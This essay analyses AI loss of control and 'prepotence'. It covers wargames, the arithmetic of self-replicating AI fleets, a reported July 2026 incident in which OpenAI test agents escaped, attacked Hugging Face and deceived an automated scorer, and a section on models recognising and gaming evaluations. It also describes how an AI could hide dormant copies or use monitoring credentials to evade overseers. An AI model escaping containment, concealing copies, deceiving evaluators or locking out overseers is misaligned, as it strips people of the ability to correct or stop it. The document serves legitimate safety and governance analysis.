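Before they learned this, the participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They found some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres the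 attack might have reached.

The participants also disagreed about what to ask of the public, and the two groups that discussed this did not settle it. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but participants thought the government would struggle to do so. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and many robots might have come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would need. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second round.

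That pessimism comes partly from the script, in which the AI had already spread through the world's digital systems. Smith and colleagues collected the participants' judgements and did not test whether any shutdown would work. The disagreement about China is stronger evidence, because it didn't depend on the AI having spread so far. It shows how an unidentified attacker could delay international cooperation in the days when it would help most.

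Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps in preparation. It reports that governments and companies have not agreed on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best, and have no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. The study recommends that developers write and practise procedures for raising the alarm, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

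### The arithmetic of delay

An invented example shows how quickly a delay could matter. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI are running and their number doubles every three days. After 30 days they have doubled ten times, so there are

1,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000 copies.

If people remove a fraction f of the copies after each doubling, the number of copies changes by a factor of 2(1 − f) every three days. The fleet shrinks only if this factor is below 1, so people must remove more than half of the copies after each doubling. If they removed 40%, the fleet would still grow by a fifth every three days.

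Now suppose that people can remove 80% of the copies after each doubling, which reduces the fleet by 60% every three days.

| Day the response begins | Copies running | Removals needed in the next three days | Days until fewer than one copy is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 23 |
| 12 | 16,000 | 25,600 | 32 |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 1,638,400 | 45 |

A month's delay only doubles the length of the clean-up, but it means people must remove about a thousand times as many copies in the first three days. In practice, they could not keep removing 80% of the fleet however large it grew. If they could remove at most 50,000 copies every three days, they could shrink the fleet only while it had fewer than 50,000 copies. It would reach that number on about day 17, so a response that began on day 20 would fail unless people found a faster method.

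The fleet cannot keep doubling forever, because it would run out of suitable computers. Suppose only 200,000 computers are both powerful enough to run a copy and open to attack. The fleet would then approach that limit after about three to four weeks and never reach a million. A large model that needs expensive chips would have a much lower limit than a small one that can run on an ordinary computer.

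The ceiling also changes what slow removal can achieve. Let K be the number of suitable computers, b the rate at which each copy would make new ones if every suitable computer were free, and d the rate at which people remove copies. As free computers become scarce, new copies appear more slowly, and the fleet settles at about

N = K(1 − d/b).

Removing copies half as fast as they could multiply would therefore leave the fleet at half its ceiling, or 100,000 copies in this example. If people also repaired each computer so that no copy could return to it, the ceiling K would fall. Even slow removal could then eventually end the fleet, provided the AI did not find new ways into the repaired machines.

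These calculations treat all copies as alike. A few well-hidden copies that made no new ones for a year could survive a campaign that removed almost all the others, then start replicating again when people stopped looking. The three-day doubling time is also arbitrary, and Anthropic expected self-replicating AI to spread slowly.

### How long OpenAI took in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how long people take to notice and contain a group of AI agents. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without permission. About 700 took part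 in the attack.

The dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the escape |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about earlier agent activity, and staff decide not to stop the test | −11 |
| 8 July | Agents start to gain access to the public internet | 0 |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak | 3–5 |
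| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | 8 |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert and investigates | 11 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and starts to contain them | 12 |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the main model's family | 15 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model | 17 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it had missed | 21 |

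Most of this time passed before OpenAI understood what was happening. The hypothetical fleet would have grown 16-fold in twelve days, and 128-fold by the time OpenAI shut down the last version. The real agents were not multiplying in this way. But the company overlooked one version of the model for several days even on its own computers, and copies on strangers' computers would have been much harder to find.

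The alert of 27 June is an example of the missing thresholds that Somani and colleagues describe. The staff on duty saw signs that something was wrong but decided they didn't need to stop the test. A month earlier, another team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

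This was a fairly easy case for containment. OpenAI controlled the computers its models ran on, so it could switch them off without anyone else's permission. It also found little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers, although they had tried to deceive the automated scoring system. OpenAI's success in shutting the agents down is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI that resisted could be stopped.

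Axios reports that, during the incident, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. An AI that was trying to stay in operation might use such access to hide its activity from the people responsible for stopping it, or to lock them out, so a developer's off switch is reliable only if the AI cannot reach the systems that operate the switch.

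OpenAI could still halt its work after the attack. It stopped the main model and ended training and use of models derived from it. In late August it was still pausing some work and delaying the release of its next model, Astra. These pauses show that a company could interrupt valuable projects while keeping control of its own computers. They are not evidence that anyone could recall a model after copies had spread elsewhere, and one company's pause does not oblige its competitors to stop.

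### The case for ordinary institutions

Some researchers think institutions would keep enough points of control to prevent an AI from becoming unstoppable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, over decades. They expect people to control it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They also expect organisations to give a system important powers only after it has performed reliably in less important roles. They want many institutions to be able to withstand and correct failures, and oppose keeping AI in a few hands, partly because that would create single points of failure.

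Their argument gives a reason not to look for a single decisive weapon like those in Vermeer's paper. A spreading AI needs electricity, computers and network connections, and it may need money to rent servers. Power companies, cloud providers, network operators, banks and software makers could each make its spread more difficult. Suppose that each of five institutions removes 15% of the copies in every doubling period, and that their efforts are independent. The share removed is then

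1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%.

That is enough to shrink the fleet, although no single institution comes close to removing half. But if all five find the same easy-to-find copies, they remove only 15% between them, and the fleet keeps growing. What the institutions can achieve together therefore depends on how many there are and whether they have different ways of finding and stopping the AI.

The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and had already replaced two stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted the company about them. The maker of the software through which the agents had escaped worked with OpenAI on repairs. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. But all of this came after the agents had broken in. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards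 on purpose to measure what its models could do. A powerful system may get opportunities to cause harm during testing, before people have come to trust it in a less important role.

The online post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from a superintelligence. The post points out that such protection would also work against a hostile state or company with an AI that obeyed it. If the protection worked, institutions would not need to find every copy of the AI, because the surviving copies could do little damage.

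*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, written by a participant in a different exercise, reaches a much less hopeful conclusion. It describes a game in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in AI. The players agreed to an international shutdown and unplugged the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and regain power.

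That was the players' opinion, so it is weak evidence about what would really happen, but it reflects a central disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, and on their view an AI confined to a few computers would have very little power, however intelligent it was. The players believed that enough intelligence would let it gain power by hacking or by manipulating people. If they are right, people would have to remove every copy or be able to defeat the AI each time it returned, whereas removing nearly every copy would be enough if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

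### What the evidence supports on each reading

The unanimity reading assumes that everyone agrees to stop the AI. On that reading, there is no good evidence that any present system is unstoppable, since people own and maintain the computers it needs and could switch them off. The harm from a worldwide shutdown is uncertain, because none of the RAND studies estimates how many people would die. For a future AI that could maintain itself, Vermeer gives good reasons to doubt that existing tools would be enough. But he did not examine what all countries could do together, so he has not shown that a united humanity would fail to stop it.

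The evidence is more troubling on the feasible-coordination reading, which counts only efforts that real institutions could organise. The American participants in Robot Insurgency had no ready plan for shutting down infected machines, and they could not choose between confronting China and cooperating with it until they knew who had attacked. OpenAI, which directly controlled its models, took twelve days to begin containing them, and governments that had to agree first would probably take longer. Still, OpenAI did stop its agents, and no AI has yet shown that it could outlast a determined international effort. The evidence gives reason to doubt that institutions would respond well to a fast-spreading AI, but it does not show that they would fail.

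People's chances of stopping the spreading fleet depend on how soon they notice it and whether they can remove more than half of the copies in each doubling period. They could probably stop a slow-growing fleet with ordinary repairs and removals, even without worldwide agreement. A fast-growing one could outgrow those efforts within weeks, and an internet shutdown might then delay it without stopping it.

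Methods for finding hidden copies would be of little use against the machine economy, because its mines and factories have known locations. Cutting off their power or supplies would be more effective, unless the firms produced both themselves. An internet shutdown would interrupt the firms' trade, but it would also interrupt services people depend on.

The officials in charge of the obedient state system could stop it without any of these methods. If they refused, other countries would face a government with protected data centres, its own networks and perhaps nuclear weapons. Deleting stray copies or shutting down the public internet would probably not stop the system, and attacking it with electromagnetic pulses could start a nuclear war.

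## Telling whether a change can be undone, and from what date

Stopping a machine does not undo what it has already done. If an automated industry cleared a forest, people might be able to switch off its equipment in an afternoon, but a new forest would take decades to grow. Critch and Krueger define a technology as prepotent only if no group of humans alive at the time would have the "ability to reverse or stop the transformative impact of the technology".

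### Stopping a change without undoing it

Read literally, the clause means that a technology is not prepotent if people could do either. If S stands for "people could stop the change" and R for "people could reverse it", the clause requires

not S and not R.

An industry that people could stop, but whose effects they could never undo, therefore falls outside the definition. So does a program that locks every computer in the world within an hour, too fast for anyone to stop, if people could unlock them all the next day.

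Extinction is damage that people can stop but not reverse. If a machine industry drained the world's wetlands, people might halt it and let the water return, but with present technology they could not bring back the species that had died out, even if everyone on Earth wanted to.

Whether people can undo the release of a model's weights depends on how much cooperation we assume. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can run the model. The company that published them can withdraw the download, but it cannot retrieve the copies that others have already made. On the unanimity reading, people could still reverse the release, because everyone who had a copy would agree to delete it. On the feasible-coordination reading, they could not, because no institution could find every copy and make every owner cooperate. If the AI had hidden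 copies of itself where nobody could find them, the release would be irreversible on both readings.

After an industry is halted, people could dismantle its factories and replant the land, but they might not be able to restore the soil within a lifetime. We can use the impact clause to decide whether that is enough, as we did for stopping. People have reversed the change if they have made its remaining effects smaller than the combined effects of everything humanity has done to the Earth, even if some of the land is never fully restored.

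Critch and Krueger call a technology prepotent only if people could neither stop it nor reverse it. If either condition were enough, almost every large change would qualify, because almost all of them destroy something irreplaceable. Even Critch's solar-panel robot might count, because the old geopolitics of oil would not come back after people stopped answering the door to it.

The stricter wording also has a gap, because it excludes an AI that people can stop only after the damage is done. Suppose an AI remade the Earth in four weeks and people managed to switch it off in the fifth. Taken literally, the wording means the AI was not prepotent, because people could stop it, even though nobody could undo the change. Requiring that people be able to stop the change in time fixes this. AI is then prepotent if people could neither keep its impact below humanity's nor bring it back below that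 level afterwards. This seems to be the right standard, though it still excludes smaller irreversible losses, such as the extinction of a tenth of all species, which people also have good reason to prevent.

Harm can also continue after the AI that caused it has stopped. If an AI releases a virus and then shuts down, the epidemic continues. Stix and colleagues therefore divide the difficulty of interrupting harm into two parts: preventing the AI from taking more harmful actions, and stopping the process it has already started. They compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Their measure of persistence includes how hard it is to stop the harm, but not how hard it is to reverse it.

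An emergency plan has to cover both stopping the AI and repairing the damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which halts the incident, from "threat neutralization", which removes the danger before anyone relaxes the containment. Recovery, which repairs the damage, comes last. Neutralization is a separate step because an AI might have left dormant copies on other devices, in which case turning the power back on too early would restart the incident. By this standard, a worldwide power cut that only pauses an AI has not stopped it.

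### How a system becomes prepotent without changing

Critch and Krueger date the loss of control by their deployment events, which include both new releases and changes to a technology already in use. The events are always ordered transformative, prepotent, unsurvivable, but all three would happen at the moment of release if somebody released a system that nobody could ever stop and that was certain to kill everyone.

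Each event marks the date when an outcome becomes possible or impossible to prevent, which may be long before anyone can see that outcome. For example, an industry may become prepotent before most of its factories exist.

A war can make a deployed technology prepotent by weakening humanity, a version of what Critch and Krueger call "conversion by external failures". For example, a fleet of AI copies might double every three days if left alone, but shrink because people remove 80% of the copies in each doubling period. If a war destroys half of the response teams, people can remove only 40%, and the fleet grows by a fifth every three days even though its code hasn't changed.

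Dependence instead makes a shutdown more harmful. Suppose an automated system runs power and food supplies. At first, many places still have manual controls and engineers who can use them, which would limit deaths from a shutdown to one million. Thirty years later, the engineers have retired and a shutdown would kill 500 million people. If the limit on acceptable deaths is 100 million, the system has become unstoppable, even though people could switch it off as easily as before. Gruetzemacher counts such overdependence as a form of accidental loss of control. Overdependence includes losing survival skills, losing control over infrastructure, and being unable to decide collectively to switch the machines off.

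Critch and Krueger suggest watching for general decline by measuring abilities such as numeracy, literacy, attention span and working memory. But a population might do well on all of these measures and still have nobody who knows how to restart a power grid by hand.

Critch and Krueger write that after a prepotent deployment event humanity has "no further ability" to reverse or stop the impact. This claim is stronger than their definition, which refers only to people alive at the time. If a later generation invented a way to stop the technology, it would still have been prepotent for the earlier generation, but the loss of control would not have been permanent. People alive at the time may also be able to repair their defences. If they could do so and then stop the system before its impact matched humanity's, they never lost the ability to stop it, and the system was not yet prepotent.

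### The point of no return

People who want to prevent a disaster may lose their chance long before humanity as a whole does. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the date to plan around is the point of no return, which he defines as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He thinks this could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI, and he gives three examples:

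- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving quickly. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down.
- AI tools for persuasion have made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

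In all of these examples a united humanity could still stop the AI, so none of them involves prepotence on the unanimity reading. People could leave the confined AI confined, for example, and agree not to build another. But one group of people has lost its influence, given what everyone else is likely to do.

A point of no return therefore depends on whose influence we mean and what they could do with it. A campaign group might pass its point of no return in 2030, while a government that could close data centres by decree might have until 2040. Kokotajlo also accepts that influence may fade over several years, in which case any single date is partly a choice. If a group's chance of winning strict rules fell from 40% in 2031 to 20% in 2033 and 5% in 2035, people could reasonably disagree about which year it lost the ability to reduce the risk "significantly".

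The point of no return can come after prepotence. When nobody can stop an automated economy, people may still be able to steer it away from poisoning the air. If that would greatly improve their chance of survival, the point of no return has not passed, because they can still significantly reduce the risk.

Kokotajlo's date is more useful than a prepotent deployment event for deciding how to spend the next ten years, but less useful for describing a technology, because the same technology would have a different date for each group that tried to stop it.

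### Lock-in

Under one definition of "lock-in", given in *What is lock in*, a property of the world is locked in if it is "very probable" that it will hold for "a very large amount of time". In 2021, the physicist Jess Riedel proposed a narrower definition based on the singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Under this definition, if an AGI singleton has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth. Riedel also wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, which Forethought's author page for Shulman dates to October 2022.

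The broader definition depends on what people will probably do, while prepotence depends on what they could do. A custom that everybody likes may be locked in even though everybody could abandon it tomorrow. Conversely, an unstoppable machine industry might keep changing so much that hardly any of its features last.

Riedel's definition requires one decision-maker at the top, so it could apply to a world government that used AI to preserve its values forever, but not to thousands of competing firms. That seems too narrow for a general account of irreversibility, because competition can also keep people from undoing a change. In Critch's Production Web, for example, any firm that slows down loses its place to one that doesn't.

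### Grading by the cost of regaining control

Gruetzemacher adopts the definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers AI operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required that there be no clear path to regaining control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that wording, and applies it both when AI undermines human control and when people passively give up control.

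The two wordings can lead to different verdicts. If everyone knows that cutting the power for a year would work but would kill 50 million people, there is a clear path to regaining control, but it is extremely costly. If an easy method exists but nobody has discovered it, there is no clear path, even though regaining control might not be costly.

Under the unstoppability clause, an "impossible" case is always unstoppable, but an "extremely costly" one is unstoppable only if we set a limit on acceptable deaths. Gruetzemacher treats the boundary between them as movable. Physical shutdown controls on power stations, operated by people, could turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one, and larger reserves of food and medicine would further reduce the number of deaths, but these measures have to be in place before people need them.

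For accidental loss of control, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, because he expects the harmful process to end once people break the connections between the systems. That is plausible for trading programs that are reacting to each other, but doubtful for an economy that people have come to depend on, because breaking the connections would also cut off their food and electricity.

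Stix and colleagues grade incidents in three steps:

- **Deviation:** events that "cause some harm or inconvenience, but which are relatively easy to contain".
- **Bounded loss of control:** events that can do great damage and are "difficult, but possible, to contain, albeit potentially at great cost".
- **Strict loss of control:** events that are "maximally severe and permanent", such as human extinction.

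They place the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for a national-level event. Of the twelve scenarios they charted, eight were bounded loss of control and four were strict loss of control, and all four strict scenarios ended in human extinction.

The scale has no suitable place for a prepotent technology that people survive. Nobody can contain such a technology, so it is not bounded, but it is not maximally severe either. This gap exists partly because Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study, given how uncertain it is. They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say, especially in advance, when control is lost.

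The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how these definitions work in practice. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged that AI systems could not yet reliably combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and continued for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. But OpenAI could regain control by shutting down its own computers, which was neither impossible nor extremely costly, so this was not a loss of control under the 2026 definition. On the scale from Stix and colleagues, it was probably a deviation, unless the damage was much greater than it appeared.

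These definitions all leave control undefined. Chin and colleagues find the same omission in much of the literature. The omission matters most when people lose control gradually. In an automated economy, consumers might still choose what to buy and shareholders might still vote, so two observers could use the same definition and date the loss of control ten years apart.

### A timeline of the machine economy

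The following history is invented. It assumes that a shutdown takes two years, that the limit on acceptable deaths is 100 million, and that nobody could undo the firms' effects on soil, rivers and climate once those effects matched humanity's.

| Year | What happens | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | Automated firms spread through mining, shipping and chip-making. Left alone, they would transform the world | Transformative AI deployment event |
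| 2035 | The last serious campaign for limits on automation collapses | Kokotajlo's point of no return, for the campaigners |
| 2038 | So many voters and pension funds depend on the firms that no government could carry out a shutdown | Unstoppable on the feasible-coordination reading |
| 2040 | The firms can run without people and no longer follow their boards. A shutdown would kill 40 million people | Loss of control that is "extremely costly" to regain |
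| 2044 | A war destroys old power stations and grain reserves. A shutdown would now kill 300 million | Prepotent AI deployment event, with the limit on deaths |
| 2049 | It becomes too late to finish a shutdown before 2051 | Prepotent AI deployment event, without a limit on deaths |
| 2051 | The firms' impact matches humanity's | The change is as large as the impact clause requires |
| 2056 | The firms' defences can withstand any attack | Loss of control that is "impossible" to reverse |
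| 2063 | Pollution makes human extinction certain | Unsurvivable AI deployment event, and strict loss of control |

The definitions give dates up to 28 years apart for when this history becomes irreversible, although they all describe the same firms. In 2038 the firms still need human workers, so they are not yet an AI system that could be prepotent. From 2040 they are such a system, but a united humanity could still stop them at a cost within the limit.

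The war of 2044 makes the firms prepotent five years earlier, though the firms themselves are unchanged. This assumes that people would need ten years to rebuild the power stations and refill the grain stores, which would take them past 2051. If they needed only three, they could rebuild by 2047 and finish a shutdown by 2049, and the firms would not have become prepotent in 2044. The date of prepotence therefore depends as much on the speed of rebuilding as on the damage.

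Between 2049 and 2056, people could still regain control of the firms if they accepted enough deaths, but they could no longer prevent or undo the transformation. Whether it was too late during those years therefore depends on whether the question is about control or about the state of the Earth.

Riedel's kind of lock-in never happens in this history, because the firms keep competing and no single agency is in charge. Under the broader definition, the firms' dominance is locked in once it is very likely to last. This could happen as early as 2035, if a careful observer could already tell that nobody would act.

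The campaigners' date of 2035 is also less certain than it looks. If they could still persuade the firms in 2050 to clean up their waste, they could prevent the extinction, and their point of no return would come after prepotence. But for anyone who hopes to stop the firms altogether, the years before 2038 matter most, because governments could still shut them down then, and the Earth would look much as it does today.

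### Undoing the effects of the three cases

Although the spreading fleet would be hard to stop, many of its effects would be easy to undo once people had removed the copies. They could reinstall software and restore data from backups, but they could not make stolen information secret again. The fleet would do irreversible damage if it disrupted power or food supplies for long enough to kill people. It might become prepotent long after its release, for example if a war weakened the teams removing it.

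The machine economy would become irreversible gradually, and people would probably disagree about the date even afterwards. Its factories would be easier to remove than its effects on soil and climate, so people would have to halt it well before its impact matched humanity's if they wanted to be able to undo the change.

The obedient state system doesn't meet the 2026 definition of loss of control, however badly the government behaves, because its officials still control it. They could stop it at any time, but the deaths it had already caused could not be undone. If they used it to keep their values in force worldwide forever, the result would be close to Riedel's lock-in, though the system would still not be prepotent on the unanimity reading.

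## Recognising prepotence before deployment

Deployment is the only conclusive test of whether a system is prepotent. Engineers can load a prototype bridge until it breaks and then build a stronger one, but people who deploy a prepotent system can, by definition, neither stop it nor undo its effects, so they learn what it is too late to act on it. A deployment that goes well also proves little about later years, because a technology can become prepotent while it is in use.

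An assessor has to predict what the system could do, whether it would stop when asked, and how well people could resist it if it refused. Laboratory tests mainly provide evidence about what it could do. More realistic tests, with real tools and network connections, are more informative but also more dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident as one reason to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training.

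### Two ways to miss it

Critch and Krueger use "unrecognized prepotence" for cases where developers deploy a system without realising that it is prepotent or will become so. It is one of five routes they describe to a deployment that humanity would not survive. In "deployment, then prepotence", the system becomes prepotent only after release. Its developers may lack information about how it interacts with the world, ignore the information they have, or study it carefully and still fail to foresee the result. In "prepotence, then deployment", the system is already prepotent at release, and the developers either never check or reach the wrong answer. Better testing before release would help only with this second form. To catch a system that becomes prepotent later, somebody has to keep monitoring both the system and the people who depend on it.

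Critch and Krueger think that a prepotent system is also more likely to be misaligned, by which they mean that humanity would not survive it, if nobody recognised its prepotence. Developers choose safety measures based on what they believe a system can do. If they think they have built a program for managing warehouses, they might check whether it overcharges customers, but not whether it would leave the air breathable after a century of unstoppable growth.

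A selection effect strengthens this argument. A team that knows its system is prepotent will usually deploy it only if it is very confident that people would survive, whereas a team that doesn't know has no reason to hesitate. But the argument doesn't establish a probability, and it is weaker for developers who apply strict safety measures to every model, whatever they expect it to do.

### What developers measure instead

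Critch and Krueger called for a rigorous scientific theory of how to recognise prepotence. Without one, developers rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. The table includes the thresholds that come closest to prepotence.

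| Threshold | What would meet it | Related part of prepotence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | A model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step | Spreading and avoiding removal |
| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement (one indicator) | AI progress five times as fast as before, for several months | Outdoing human researchers, but only in AI |
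| Anthropic: automated research | Models that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation | Outdoing human researchers, mainly in AI |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Systems that people rely on heavily, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" | Irreversibility |

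None of these thresholds is the same as prepotence. Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest, because it refers to irreversible effects and accounts for how much people rely on a system and what the system can access. But it concerns the odds of a later catastrophe, and a system could raise those odds while people could still switch it off.

Systems can also cross a threshold without being close to prepotent. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave another model the same rating in November and released it to a small group of vetted customers. Conversely, an automated economy might become prepotent even if none of its models crossed any company's threshold, because each company assesses its own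 models.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. These criteria would exclude prepotence, because nobody can measure it directly before deployment. It makes sense for a company to track abilities that it can measure, but somebody still has to judge whether those abilities together would make a system prepotent. An assessor could supplement the thresholds by asking who could stop the system, by what means, and how many people would die in the process.

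### A threshold that developers may have missed

Anthropic's experience with its research threshold shows how hard it can be to recognise even one part of prepotence. The company defines doubled progress as making in one year the progress it would otherwise expect in two. In its example, better hardware and methods normally give the equivalent of 9 times as much computing power in a year, so doubled progress would mean 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, not 18 times.

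METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. The benchmark scores behind that finding gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That range is too wide to settle whether the pace had doubled. Much of the evidence also came from unreleased models, which outsiders could not have examined. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump.

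METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the announcement covers the company's overall progress.

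If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise an acceleration in its own laboratory. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had acknowledged not always spotting such accelerations immediately, and warned that it might miss them again. In February, Anthropic (2026) had said that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its research threshold had been reached, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. These admissions go against the company's interest, which makes them more credible than its reassurances.

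OpenAI's indicator for self-improvement might be triggered even later. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it is met. The indicator requires progress at five times the old rate for "several months". If that means six months, the total is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 years' worth, plus any progress made while the pace was rising. The critique also objects that no outside evaluator had checked this category for GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI does not define the "generational" improvement to be measured. It proposes that OpenAI halt when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be clearer, but it would still measure only one ability.

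### Models that recognise a test

All of these assessments rely on a model showing in tests what it could do elsewhere. Critch and Krueger describe two ways this could fail. Developers who keep discarding models that display dangerous abilities might end up selecting one that has such abilities but doesn't display them. Or a system that can plan and reason about people might learn that passing a test helps it pursue its objective. Neither explanation depends on whether the machine "intends" to deceive anyone.

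Anthropic warns in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it lists among the argument's limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If so, tests of dangerous behaviour would also be less reliable, because a model might behave well only when it recognised the test.

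Testers can also underestimate a model that isn't hiding its abilities. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. But a low score can result from a weak model, poor testing or concealment, and the score alone does not show which.

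Assessing AI systems is also harder when AI does much of the research behind the assessment. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for very high standards of evidence once research is automated, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that 1% of the systems submitted for assessment are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones, but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system which passes is dangerous:

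(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that concealment cuts the share of dangerous systems caught to 50%. For 10,000 systems, the results would be as follows.

| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that pass | 10 | 50 |
| Dangerous systems flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Harmless systems that pass | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Harmless systems flagged | 495 | 495 |
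| Chance that a system which passes is dangerous | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a flagged system is dangerous | 15% | 9% |

With concealment, a system that passes the test is five times as likely to be prepotent, but the overall pass rate rises only from 94.2% to 94.6%. An assessor who looked only at the pass rate would probably not notice that the test had become much worse.

The risk also grows with each system released. If developers released 20 systems that had each passed, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 2% with the better test and 10% with the worse one. A second test would help only if it could catch dangerous systems that the first one missed, so repeating the same test on a system that recognises it would tell developers almost nothing new.

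These results depend heavily on the invented figure of 1%. If 10% of the systems were dangerous, a system that passed the better test would have about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. Assessors have no record of past cases of prepotence from which to estimate the share of systems that are dangerous or the share of those that a test would catch, so they should work through a range of values rather than report a single probability.

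Whether a 0.1% risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing a harmless system brings a benefit B and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss L. Releasing a system that has passed is worthwhile on average only if L is less than about 940 times B (9,405 ÷ 10). With concealment, the limit falls to about 190 times B. Permanently losing control of the Earth could easily exceed either limit, so a pass on a test this accurate would not justify releasing a system that had a 1% chance of being prepotent before the test.

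### How much margin to leave

A cautious assessor would therefore stop well short of prepotence, once the evidence can no longer rule out a crucial ability. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. After further tests, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

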